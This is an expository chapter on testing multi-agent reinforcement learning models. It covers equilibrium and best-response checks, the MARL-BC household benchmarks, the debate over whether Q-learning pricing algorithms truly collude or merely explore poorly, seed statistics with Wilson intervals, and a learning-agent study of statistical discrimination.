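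An equilibrium between two types also may not be an equilibrium among all possible policies. In the invented example, if an agent could earn 26 among three constant shooters by firing only at those who approach its own patch, universal firing would no longer be an equilibrium, although every number in the table would still be correct. Adding types quickly increases the number of mixes to simulate, since twelve agents can form 13 mixes of two types, 91 of three and 455 of four.

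Frozen policies also can't adapt, so agents that learned to harvest under constant fire may behave poorly in a peaceful group because they never trained in one. The diagram shows what an agent would earn by switching now, before anyone has adapted.

### Retraining one agent against frozen others

The best-response test allows for policies outside the two types. A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against the policies of the other players, and in a Nash equilibrium every player has one. The modeller freezes all agents except one, trains that agent further, and measures how much its return improves. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, $\pi_i$ its current policy and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of the others, the most it could gain is

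$$\varepsilon_i = \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

The policies form an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε.

Suppose an agent collects 60 apples per episode and retraining raises this to 75. Then the original policies were not an equilibrium, and ε is at least 15. If retraining raises the return only to 61, there may be no better policy, or the algorithm may have failed to find it. Apart from measurement noise, the test gives a lower bound on ε, because an incomplete search can only understate the possible gain. Rawat mistakenly calls such values upper bounds. A small gain is stronger evidence of a near-equilibrium if the modeller has retrained the agent several times, with different seeds and a second algorithm.

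The test can be exact in a very small game. Rawat tried three learning methods on Kuhn poker, which has three cards and only 64 deterministic strategies per player, so a computer can check them all. After 2,000 rounds of learning, two of the methods had reduced the players' combined possible gain to below 0.01. With the third, a version of fictitious play, the gain barely changed after round 500 and ended at about 0.33. Its strategies were stable but far from equilibrium, so a flat learning curve is not enough to show that agents have reached one.

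In the commons, a modeller could freeze eleven agents from episode 3,000 and retrain the twelfth. If that agent learned to earn more by guarding a corner than by firing at everyone, the equilibrium in the Schelling diagram would hold only if agents were limited to the diagram's two types.

### An economy with 100 consumers and ten firms

*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this test to a simulated economy. Consumers decide where to work, for how many hours and what to buy. Ten firms set prices and wages, and a government taxes income and profits and shares the revenue equally among consumers. The model drops economists' common assumption that prices adjust until supply equals demand. Instead, firms choose prices from a fixed list, and the program rations goods that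 run short. This makes the model more flexible but harder to solve by conventional methods.

When all the agents trained from the start, the economy often shut down. A firm that is still exploring may charge very high prices or pay nothing, and consumers can then learn that work is pointless. Curry and colleagues therefore trained the agents in stages:

1. Consumers learn first, with fixed prices and wages and no taxes. The penalty for working starts low and gradually rises.
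2. The range of possible prices and wages widens, while the firms' networks remain untrained.
3. Once the full range is available, the firms begin to learn.
4. Tax rates widen from zero in the same way, and then the government begins to learn.

During staged training, each newly trained type of agent was rewarded for varying its actions, and this reward was reduced over time so that the others could adapt. The economy collapsed much less often with staged training.

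After training, the researchers retrained one type of agent at a time while the other two stayed frozen. Over ten seeds, consumers improved by less than 3% of their gain in the original training, firms by less than 10% and the government by less than 1%. In most runs the improvement was much smaller. The gains were much larger in the same test halfway through training, so the agents had moved closer to an equilibrium.

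But retraining a type is different from retraining an individual, because all 100 consumers share one network and change their policy together. Passing the test for a type is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an equilibrium among individuals. In the donation game from the first section, two cooperators would pass because they would lose by switching to defection together, but they aren't in equilibrium because either could gain by defecting alone. Two defectors are in equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone, but they would fail the test because both would gain by switching together.

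Curry and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also report that consumers' average utility sometimes fell during retraining, which they connect to competition for scarce goods. Such a fall should not count as passing the test, because individual consumers may have had a reason to deviate and made each other worse off by doing so. A cleaner test would give one consumer its own copy of the network and retrain only that copy, with the other 99 consumers frozen.

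Passing the test also doesn't make an outcome unique or plausible. In a version of the economy where firms could also export, training led to several different outcomes. Without exports, it usually led to an outcome with little work, production or consumption. These outcomes passed the test too. A firm gains nothing by raising its wage if the frozen consumers have learned to ignore wages. Exporting helps firms learn because they can sell goods even at prices too high for consumers. Curry and colleagues accept that staged training may also influence which outcome the agents reach.

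### A household with a known solution

Gabriele and colleagues started from models that economists had already solved. Their framework, MARL-BC, which they released in 2025 and published in 2026, extends the real business cycle model, in which changes in productivity drive the ups and downs of an economy. Household $i$ owns capital $k^i_t$ and supplies labour $\ell^i_t$. Its capital has productivity $\kappa^i$ and its labour has productivity $\lambda^i$. Total capital, labour and output, expressed per household, are

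$$K_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \kappa^i k^i_t, \qquad L_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda^i \ell^i_t, \qquad Y_t = A_t K_t^{\alpha} L_t^{1-\alpha}$$

where $A_t$ is the current state of technology and α is 0.36. Each household receives interest and wages in proportion to its productivity:

$$r^i_t = \alpha\frac{Y_t}{K_t}\kappa^i, \qquad w^i_t = (1-\alpha)\frac{Y_t}{L_t}\lambda^i$$

Its wealth is its income plus the capital that remains after a share δ has worn out. It consumes a fraction $\hat c^i_t$ of this wealth and keeps the rest as capital for the next step:

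$$a^i_t = w^i_t\ell^i_t + r^i_t k^i_t + (1-\delta)k^i_t, \qquad c^i_t = \hat c^i_t a^i_t, \qquad k^i_{t+1} = (1-\hat c^i_t)a^i_t$$

The reward is $\log c^i_t + b\log(1-\ell^i_t)$, so a household values both consumption and leisure, and $b$ sets the weight on leisure. The agents learn how much to consume and how much to work.

With one household, productivities of 1 and δ = 1, all capital wears out in each step, and wealth equals output. The household can't gain by moving a little consumption from today to tomorrow when

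$$\frac{1}{c_t} = \beta\,\frac{r_{t+1}}{c_{t+1}}$$

where β is the discount factor. If it always consumes the same fraction of output, tomorrow's output cancels out of the right-hand side and $k_{t+1} = \alpha\beta Y_t$. It should therefore consume a fraction 1 − αβ. With β = 0.95, this is 1 − 0.342, or 0.658. The learning household came close to the exact solution after about 10,000 steps and stayed there.

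When only 2.5% of capital wears out per step, no exact formula exists, so Gabriele and colleagues compared the household's choices with an approximate solution from Dynare, a program economists use for this purpose. The average choices agreed, and so did the path of consumption after a sudden rise in productivity. The second comparison is a stronger test, because a household could get the averages right and still respond wrongly to change.

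Agreement in reward alone would be much weaker evidence. On a similar one-household model, Rawat compared two learning algorithms with a numerical solution by dynamic programming. DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous choices, earned a return within 2% of the solution's, but its typical error in consumption was about 0.19, or 15% of normal consumption (a mean squared error of 0.037). PPO's return was almost identical to the solution's, yet its typical error was still about 7%. A study of how households consume should therefore compare the agents' choices with the solution's, as well as their rewards.

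### Many identical households

The second benchmark is a model that the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published in 1998. Its households start out identical but become unequal as some lose their jobs. To plan its savings, a household has to predict interest rates, which depend on everyone's wealth. Krusell and Smith simplified the problem by assuming that households use a linear rule to predict next period's total capital from today's. They then adjusted the rule until its predictions matched the capital that resulted from the households' saving.

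Gabriele and colleagues trained 20 such households with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards some randomness in its choices. Technology alternates between a good and a bad state, and unemployment is about 4% in good times and 10% in bad ones. The households choose only how much to consume. Three features of the trained economy resembled the original model:

- Total capital was almost perfectly linear in its previous value ($R^2$ above 0.99), although nobody had given the households a linear rule.
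- The Gini coefficient of wealth rose from 0.08 before training to 0.18. The original value was 0.25.
- Poor households consumed a much larger fraction of their wealth than rich ones, and the fraction hardly changed at high levels of wealth.

The third similarity is the most informative, because it concerns what the households learned to do. The first is weak evidence, since almost any slowly changing quantity forms a nearly straight line when plotted against its previous value. In the run the researchers illustrate, the Gini coefficient was more than a quarter below the original, and they report a range of 0.17 to 0.4 across repeated runs. This range includes the original value but also much more unequal economies.

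The researchers did not compare the amount of capital with a solved model, and a rough calculation suggests that they should have. If consumption is steady, a household has no reason to save more or less when β(1 + *r* − δ) = 1. With the stated β of 0.95 and δ of 0.025, this gives an interest rate of about 0.078, at which the production function implies about 11 units of capital per household. The trained households held about 25, and the interest rate was about 0.03. The households may have saved extra in case they lost their jobs, but solving the model with the same settings would show whether that explains such a large difference.

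Gabriele and colleagues write that their framework "converges" to the Krusell–Smith equilibrium as the number of households grows, but acknowledge that proving this for independent learners is an open problem. SAC earned similar rewards with 10 to 500 households, which is encouraging, but similar rewards can come from different choices.

### Beyond the solved cases

The researchers then made the 20 households unequal from the start by varying their capital productivity. Fourteen had a productivity of 1, three had a lower one and three a higher one. With productivities of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.33. When the lowest value was 0, the coefficient rose to 0.61, and the least productive households learned to consume nearly all their wealth at every step. In another experiment, nine households differed in both capital and labour productivity, and the more productive ones became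 wealthier. Training also worked with 529 households and took about two hours on an ordinary processor.

Gabriele and colleagues point out that economists often write this hand-to-mouth behaviour into their models, whereas here the households learned it. The behaviour makes some sense, because these households' savings earn no interest and lose 2.5% of their value each step. But the households also have a strong reason to keep some savings, because they have no income when unemployed and the logarithm in the reward heavily penalizes very low consumption. The learned behaviour could be close to optimal, or the households could have failed to learn to prepare for a rare disaster. Agreement with the two solved models can't show which is true, because neither model contains a household whose savings earn nothing.

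A successful limiting case is good evidence that the program implements the equations correctly and that the algorithm can find a known solution under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about nearby cases, and it may be little help in predicting cases where the agents affect each other in new ways. In MARL-BC, for example, DDPG solved the one-household model but performed badly with large populations. The lone agent in the commons study learned to harvest sustainably, but groups of the same learners stripped the orchard. According to Rawat, the AI Economist, a system that learns tax policy, matched the theoretical optimum in a one-step economy, but this does not validate the taxes it chose in a richer one.

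Rawat distinguishes between using reinforcement learning to solve an economic model and using it to describe how households learn. For the second purpose, finding that a trained agent acts like a perfectly rational household would not show that people do.

A modeller can move beyond a solved case in small steps by changing one setting gradually. In MARL-BC, the modeller could lower three households' capital productivity from 1 to 0 in stages and run a best-response test at each. The test could be nearly exact because, with the other households' policies held fixed, one household's savings problem is small enough to solve at least approximately by dynamic programming. Comparing that solution with the learned policy would show whether spending almost everything was a good choice.

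## Telling a social mechanism from a training artefact

A training artefact is a pattern that comes from the learning algorithm or its settings rather than from the social situation in the model. The poorest households in MARL-BC spent nearly everything, which would be an artefact if they did so because they had failed to learn to save. Researchers have studied this problem closely in pricing algorithms, which in many simulations learn to set prices above the competitive level.

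### Two firms and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products. In each period the firms set their prices simultaneously, and each receives its profit as a reward. A unit costs 1 to make. If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93. The firms can choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97.

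Each firm was an independent Q-learner with a table. It observed both firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and 3,375 table entries. In period $t$, it chose a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$. At the main setting of β = 0.000004, this probability is 37% after 250,000 periods and 2% after a million. A run ended when neither firm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

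Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. In this market $\pi^N$ is 0.223 and $\pi^M$ is 0.338. The average gain at the main settings was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.320, or 44% more than under competition. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 runs each, the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%.

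High prices alone do not show collusion, which economists usually define as a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Such agents cannot sustain a threat of retaliation, so they had probably just failed to learn.

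Calvano and colleagues therefore tested similar conditions. Agents without memory had a profit gain only slightly higher than rounding prices to a grid could produce. The gain also fell as agents became less patient, down to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35, but it rose slightly at lower discount factors, contrary to theory. The researchers suspect that the discount factor also changes how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. Even a setting with a clear economic meaning can therefore affect the outcome through the learning algorithm.

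### Forcing a price cut

To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues made one trained firm cut its price for a single period. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, regardless of the size of the cut. Both prices then rose again, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it cost the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. After small cuts, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. They argue that punishment would explain this further fall, but a mechanical return to a resting point would not.

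*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) distinguishes costly punishment from ordinary undercutting. A firm that undercuts a cheaper rival may just be choosing the most profitable price at that moment, as firms do in competitive markets. Giving up profit to hurt the rival would be much stronger evidence of an attempt to collude.

The demand function in Calvano and colleagues' market allows a rough check on whether the trained firms were punishing a price cut. If one firm charges 1.78, the other's most profitable one-period cut is to 1.62. Against a rival at 1.62, the best one-period price is about 1.54, which is what the trained firms charged. Against a rival at 1.74, it is about 1.59. The observed 1.54 is slightly lower than that, but ordinary competition would also have taken the price below the forced cut. On this evidence the response looks less like deliberate punishment, although, as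 Dorner notes, ordinary undercutting can sometimes be enough to deter price cuts.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, repeated the test over 80 runs and added a forced price rise. The other firm could have gained customers by keeping its price, but it cut its price here too. Grondin and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to return to a familiar price after any shock, without a truly collusive strategy.

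A rule of charging less after anything unfamiliar could still make undercutting unprofitable, even if it did not arise for that purpose. To test whether this threat matters, a modeller could fix one firm's price at 1.78 and train the other firm from scratch with the original exploration schedule. If the learner learns to undercut, its exploration was adequate for that task, and the rival's reaction becomes a more plausible explanation for the high prices. If it keeps charging 1.78, it has missed an obvious gain.

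Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, accept the punishment interpretation, though they call it a modelling assumption. They measure how much a firm's choices depend on whether its rival has defected. If a firm with two prices chooses the high one 90% of the time after cooperation and 30% after a defection, the distance between the two patterns is 0.6. Penalising this distance during training substantially reduced collusion. But their method also pushes agents directly towards the competitive outcome, so the reduction may not be due only to removing retaliation.

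### Exploration that ends too soon

Abada and Lambin (2023) offer a different explanation. Their agents buy and sell a storable good, as operators of large batteries do with electricity, and quickly reach decisions that look collusive. Abada and Lambin show that the apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. They also find that a regulator may be able to prevent it by intervening while the agents learn.

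An invented example shows how this can happen. A rival charges a high price in every period and never reacts. The firm earns 3 by matching that price and 4 by undercutting it. With a discount factor of 0.95, its table entry for the high price settles at 3/0.05 = 60. Undercutting once and then returning to the high price is worth 4 + 0.95 × 60 = 61, so the firm should undercut. But suppose the entry for undercutting is still 40, from a time when the rival chose prices at random. With a learning rate of 0.15, one undercut raises the entry to 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 61 = 43.15, and it takes 19 undercuts to exceed 60. If exploration stops before that, the firm keeps charging the high price even though the rival would not have punished it for undercutting.

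Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that agents with a memory of the last prices can get stuck in a similar way. If every table entry starts at zero and all firms happen to charge the high price throughout exploration, the entry for repeating that price becomes positive while the alternatives stay at zero. The firms then keep the price once exploration ends, because they have never learned that undercutting pays. The same can happen at the competitive price. Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability for this outcome from a single path on which no firm ever tries another price, so the proof shows that lock-in can happen but not that it is common.

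Limited exploration may also explain the result of one of Calvano and colleagues' robustness checks. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 100, the profit gain was still 70%. But the table grew to a million entries, and each firm made only about 250,000 random choices in total, so most entries were never tried at random. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the larger table would need more exploration.

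Failure to learn cannot fully explain the result at the main settings. The tables were small enough for the researchers to calculate each firm's exact best response to its rival's final policy. In about half of the runs, both firms were playing best responses, so neither could have earned more by undercutting, given how its rival would have reacted. On average, a firm gave up only 0.2% of its payoff by not playing its best response.

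### The review by den Boer and colleagues

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the same algorithm in a market with only two prices, where they could work out which pairs of strategies form a collusive equilibrium. Learning was slow and often failed to reach one, and many of the high prices came from other strategies. They also show that strategies without any collusion can produce the same sequence of prices after a forced cut.

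Their objection about time is harder to answer. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profits after the first 100 periods make up 0.6% of the total weight. The algorithms take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and the profit gain counts only what they earn afterwards. The profit gain is therefore almost useless for judging whether a firm with that discount factor would want to use the algorithm.

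Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms learn slowly, but note that profits begin to rise long before they settle and that firms could train them in advance. Grondin and colleagues found that deep Q-learners with a memory of ten periods reached high prices faster than table-based learners, though they still needed many periods.

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated competitors use the same algorithm, with the same settings and available prices, and start at the same time. It argues that real firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate these choices. It limits its conclusion to the evidence so far and leaves open whether other algorithms could collude on their own.

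Replacing the learning rule can also remove the high prices. Den Boer and colleagues report that prices became competitive when Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let agents account for what other prices would have earned, not only the price they had charged. This supports the exploration explanation, since agents that can calculate the value of a price cut don't have to discover it by chance.

### When firms choose their own settings

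Grondin and colleagues kept one firm's exploration schedule fixed and varied the other's. The firm that explored longer earned more, because it could keep learning after its rival had settled and then exploit the rival's fixed behaviour. High profits for both firms depended heavily on their schedules being similar. Giving all agents identical settings, as most of the studies in the earlier sections do, may therefore produce some of the coordination.

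*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the algorithms' settings as moves in a game between two designers. Each designer chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each. That gives a million pairs of designs, and the researchers ran each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds. They scored the designs by average profit over the whole period, so any profit lost to exploration lowered a design's score.

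They found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose an exploration rate of about 0.28 and prices are noisy but only slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that strongly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and that gradually reducing exploration to zero is not a best response.

Their market differs from Calvano and colleagues' in other ways, however. It has seven prices, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Designers in the main experiment could choose only constant exploration rates, so the experiment did not directly test gradually reducing them. Each best response is the highest of 1,000 averages, and each average comes from 40 runs, so a worse design could rank first by chance. Rerunning the best few designs with new seeds would show whether the equilibrium holds.

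Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reaches what looks like the opposite result. Two players choose constant exploration rates for Q-learners without memory and care about average payoffs in the long run. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium both players earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on the fact that a player can always choose never to explore:

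- If the other player explores, the algorithm that never explores settles on the competitive action. The other algorithm sometimes cooperates by accident, so the non-explorer earns more than the competitive payoff.
- If neither explores, both long-run payoffs exceed the competitive payoff.

Each player can therefore secure more than the competitive payoff whatever the other does, so neither would accept less in equilibrium. In simulations, players explored more than was best for them jointly, which weakened collusion but did not eliminate it.

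Conjeaud calls any equilibrium with payoffs above the one-shot level collusive, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, suppose both agents have learned to defect but choose at random 20% of the time. Each then cooperates in 10% of rounds and earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 on average, which is above the one-shot equilibrium payoff of 0 even though the agents haven't coordinated. Conjeaud's simulated agents did go further, alternating between phases of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

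The two studies are therefore compatible. Profits in Carissimo and colleagues' equilibrium are also slightly above the competitive level, and random prices may account for part of the excess. A modeller can separate this effect by using a baseline from Calvano and colleagues, who calculated what firms would earn if they charged the competitive price whenever they were not exploring.

### Mixed populations

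Agents that train together also adapt to each other's habits. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained firms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The tendency towards high prices therefore didn't depend on the pair, although the exact prices did.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested mixed pairs that included language models, which set prices in response to written instructions. Average prices compared with the competitive level were:

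| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner with a frozen policy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Differences in patience, information and algorithm reduced prices, while a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow. The comparison with a Q-learner that is still learning is less informative, because the researchers looked for sustained collusion within 1,000 periods, and Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands in Calvano and colleagues' market.

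Simulations of other mixtures of algorithms have given conflicting results. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so better algorithms could make the problem disappear. But Conjeaud describes simulations by Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas in which a Q-learner faced a quite different optimisation method and both charged high prices. Grondin and colleagues also obtained high prices with a more flexible agent that learned from a rival's past behaviour. In one version, though, they rewarded the agent for the rival's profit as well as its own, which comes close to rewarding collusion directly.

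Evidence from real markets also suggests that the mixture of competitors matters. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. Grondin and colleagues caution that such studies cannot separate the effects of collusion from those of better pricing models introduced at the same time.

### Tests for other models

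In the pricing case, the simulated agents resemble software that a firm might use. If firms did use it, a high price caused by poor exploration would still harm customers. The agents in a simulated commons usually stand for people, so a pattern caused by the exploration schedule is relevant to a real commons only if people explore in a similar way.

The tests from the pricing debate can be applied to any learned pattern. Here they are for a commons in which agents appear to defend territories:

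| Test | Result that supports a social explanation | Result that suggests an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Explore for longer | Territories remain after agents have often tried crossing borders | Territories fade |
| Halve and double the learning rate | Territories are about as common | They appear only in a narrow range |
| Use smaller or larger movements | Borders form in similar places | Borders follow the size of a step |
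| Train ten times longer | Territories persist | They were a passing phase |
| Replace the algorithm | Another competent learner also defends territory | Only one algorithm does |
| Mix algorithms or separately trained agents | Borders return after a short adjustment | Borders never return |
| Disturb trained agents | Owners respond to intruders but ignore harmless passers-by | They respond the same way to anything unusual |
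| Check best responses | Retraining an owner or an intruder gains little | An intruder easily learns to earn more |

None of these tests is conclusive on its own. If agents trained with a second algorithm form no territories, the modeller first has to check that they can collect apples, since many of the A2C agents in Fruit Market never learned to pick fruit.

Some changes also affect more than one thing. A finer set of actions, for example, leaves less exploration for each action unless the modeller extends training, as the case with 100 prices illustrates. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* reports that Q-learners taking turns to set prices reached collusive equilibria when few prices were available. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in price cycles that were still above the competitive level. Given this result, the modeller could keep the claim that prices are high but drop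 the claim that they are stable.

A pattern that depends on a setting may still reflect a social mechanism. If territories appear only among patient agents, patience may be part of the social explanation. A pattern that depends on the learning rate is harder to interpret socially, unless the modeller has evidence about how quickly the people being modelled learn.

### Counting trained populations

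A modeller who trains five populations and records 50 episodes from each has 250 episodes but only five independent observations of what training produces. All 50 episodes from a run use the same trained policies, so recording more of them gives a better picture of how those policies behave but no new information about how often training leads to such policies.

Suppose that agents defend territories in every episode from three runs and in none from the other two. Treating the 250 episodes as independent gives a frequency of 60%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 66%. Counting each run as a single observation gives the same frequency, but the interval widens to between 23% and 88%.

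These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs shows the pattern, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 7 of 10 seeds, the centre is (0.7 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.645 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. The pattern could be typical, or it could occur in fewer than half of all runs. Other results give:

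| Runs with the pattern | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.04 to 0.62 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.57 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Garbus and Pollack saw an agent leave food for a rival in one of their five main trials. With so few trials, the behaviour could be rare or could occur in most runs. Even if it had appeared in all five, it could still be absent from four runs out of ten.

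Calvano and colleagues followed the same principle. When a run ended in a repeating cycle of prices, they forced a price cut from every point of the cycle, averaged the responses, and counted the run once.

Results from pairing trained agents in new combinations are not independent either. Ten separately trained agents make 45 possible pairs, but each agent appears in nine of them, so one unusual agent can affect a fifth of the results. The modeller can train more agents or use a statistical method that accounts for the overlap.

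An average over runs can also be misleading. If half of the runs end at the monopoly price and half at the competitive price, no run ends near the average. Calvano and colleagues' average gain of 85% combines runs with different outcomes. Both firms settled on the same constant price in only 28% of runs, and prices followed cycles of three or more periods in 12%. A plot with one point per run would show such differences.

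The interval also applies only to the settings used in the runs. A thousand seeds at one exploration rate give a precise estimate of the frequency at that rate but no information about other rates. If a modeller can do only 100 runs and is looking for large differences, ten seeds at each of ten settings may be more useful than 100 seeds at one.

### Unreported runs and small details

Selective reporting can make an accident look like a regular result. If a pattern appears in 10% of runs, a modeller who trains 20 populations has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If a paper describes only a run with the pattern, readers cannot tell that other runs went differently.

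Choosing among settings has a similar effect. Suppose a pattern appears in half of all runs, whatever the settings. The chance that all five seeds at one setting show it is 1 in 32, but a modeller who tries 20 settings has a 47% chance of finding at least one where all five do. Reporting only that setting would wrongly suggest that the pattern is reliable and that the choice of setting matters.

Modellers can prevent this by using one set of seeds to choose the settings and a new set to report the result. They should also report how many settings and seeds they tried, when they decided to stop, and what happened in runs that failed to converge. An illustrative run is harmless if readers can see how it compares with the others. Calvano and colleagues analysed one combination of settings in detail but also showed the profit gain for all 10,000 combinations, so readers can tell that it was not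 an isolated success.

Rawat recommends publishing the code and seeds along with the settings, because small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement-learning algorithm converges at all. In the pricing studies, the starting values in the agents' tables also affected the results. Calvano and colleagues found the lowest gain when the starting values assumed that the rival would price competitively or retaliate permanently after a cut. When all entries started at the same large value and there was no random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly. High starting values make an agent try each price in turn, because a price's value in the table falls once the agent has tried it.

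How agents explore can also matter. Conjeaud cites a proof by Dolgopolov about Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma as exploration becomes very rare. If the learners explore by picking any action at random, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. If they instead try actions with higher Q-values more often, some cooperation can survive, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate.

Descriptions of the same algorithm can also differ. When several entries are tied, Calvano and colleagues' agents choose the lowest price, while den Boer and colleagues describe a version that picks among the tied prices at random. Ties should be rare with the starting tables in those two studies. But if a table starts with all zeros, every price is tied at first, and an agent that picks the lowest one and earns a profit will keep choosing it in that state until it explores.

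## Isolating a cause: discrimination and arbitrary norms

A pattern that persists across different algorithms and exploration schedules still needs an explanation. To test one, a modeller can change a single feature of the world or the agents, train new populations, and see whether the pattern changes as the explanation predicts. Modellers can't give one real town a history of prejudice and leave another without one, but they can do this in a simulation with a few lines of code. Two studies used this method, one to study discrimination and the other to study social rules that have no obvious use.

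### Judging partners by colour

Statistical discrimination means judging people by a visible trait because it has correlated in the past with a quality that is harder to see. An employer who cannot tell how reliable applicants are might judge them by their neighbourhood, without disliking the people who live there. If the employer would avoid applicants from that neighbourhood even knowing they were reliable, economists call this taste-based discrimination.

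Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps each described statistical discrimination in 1972, and traditional models treat it as a single decision. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) allows for repeated meetings, in which people can find out how a partner behaves and can leave.

Their game is a stag hunt. It has the same four payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, including $R$ for mutual cooperation and $S$ for cooperating with a defector, but orders them $R > T \ge P > S$, so nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. The only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. With $R = 3$, $T = P = 1$ and $S = 0$, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if more than a third of likely partners cooperate.

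Let $\rho$ be the probability that an agent's first partner cooperates, and $k$ the number of rounds. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare four strategies:

- A visual unconditional agent picks partners of one colour and cooperates with them whatever they do.
- A visual reciprocator also picks by colour, but leaves any partner who defects.
- An aware reciprocator picks by colour only once. It watches every pair in the first round and chooses known cooperators from then on.
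- An omniscient agent knows from the start who cooperates, which gives an upper limit.

Their total payoffs, in the same order, are

$$U_{VU} = k\left(\rho R + (1-\rho)S\right)$$

$$U_{VR} = kR - \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\left(1-(1-\rho)^k\right)(R-S)$$

$$U_{AR} = (k-1)R + \rho R + (1-\rho)S, \qquad U_{O} = kR$$

In the second formula, the agent loses $R - S$ for each defector it meets, and the fraction and bracket before $R - S$ give the expected number of defectors it meets before finding a cooperator.

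| Strategy | 2 rounds, ρ = 0.5 | 8 rounds, ρ = 0.5 | 8 rounds, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | 3 | 12 | 21.6 |
| Visual reciprocator | 3.75 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| Aware reciprocator | 4.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Omniscient | 6 | 24 | 24 |

Paying attention to behaviour adds at least 9 points over eight rounds if half the partners cooperate, but only about 2 if colour already identifies a cooperator nine times out of ten.

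The formulas also imply that even a weak link between colour and behaviour will produce full discrimination. If 60% of purple partners and 40% of teal ones cooperate, an unconditional agent earns 14.4 over eight rounds by choosing purple and 9.6 by choosing teal. It should therefore choose purple every time, just as it should if the figures were 90% and 10%.

### The boat race

To test this with learning agents, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a world in which six players cross a river in boats, either twice or eight times per episode. Apples grow on the far bank, and each boat needs two rowers. Players first have 65 steps to move around and choose a partner. In the boat, a player can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one square every three steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving at each step, and a partner who is paddling loses 0.5 reward. Anyone who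 fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

Every player is purple or teal and has a badge, a pattern of four pixels that identifies it for one episode and then changes. An agent can recognise a good partner in later races of the same episode, but not in later episodes. A Schelling diagram confirmed that paddling earns more reward than flailing when paddlers are common and less when they are rare, as in a stag hunt.

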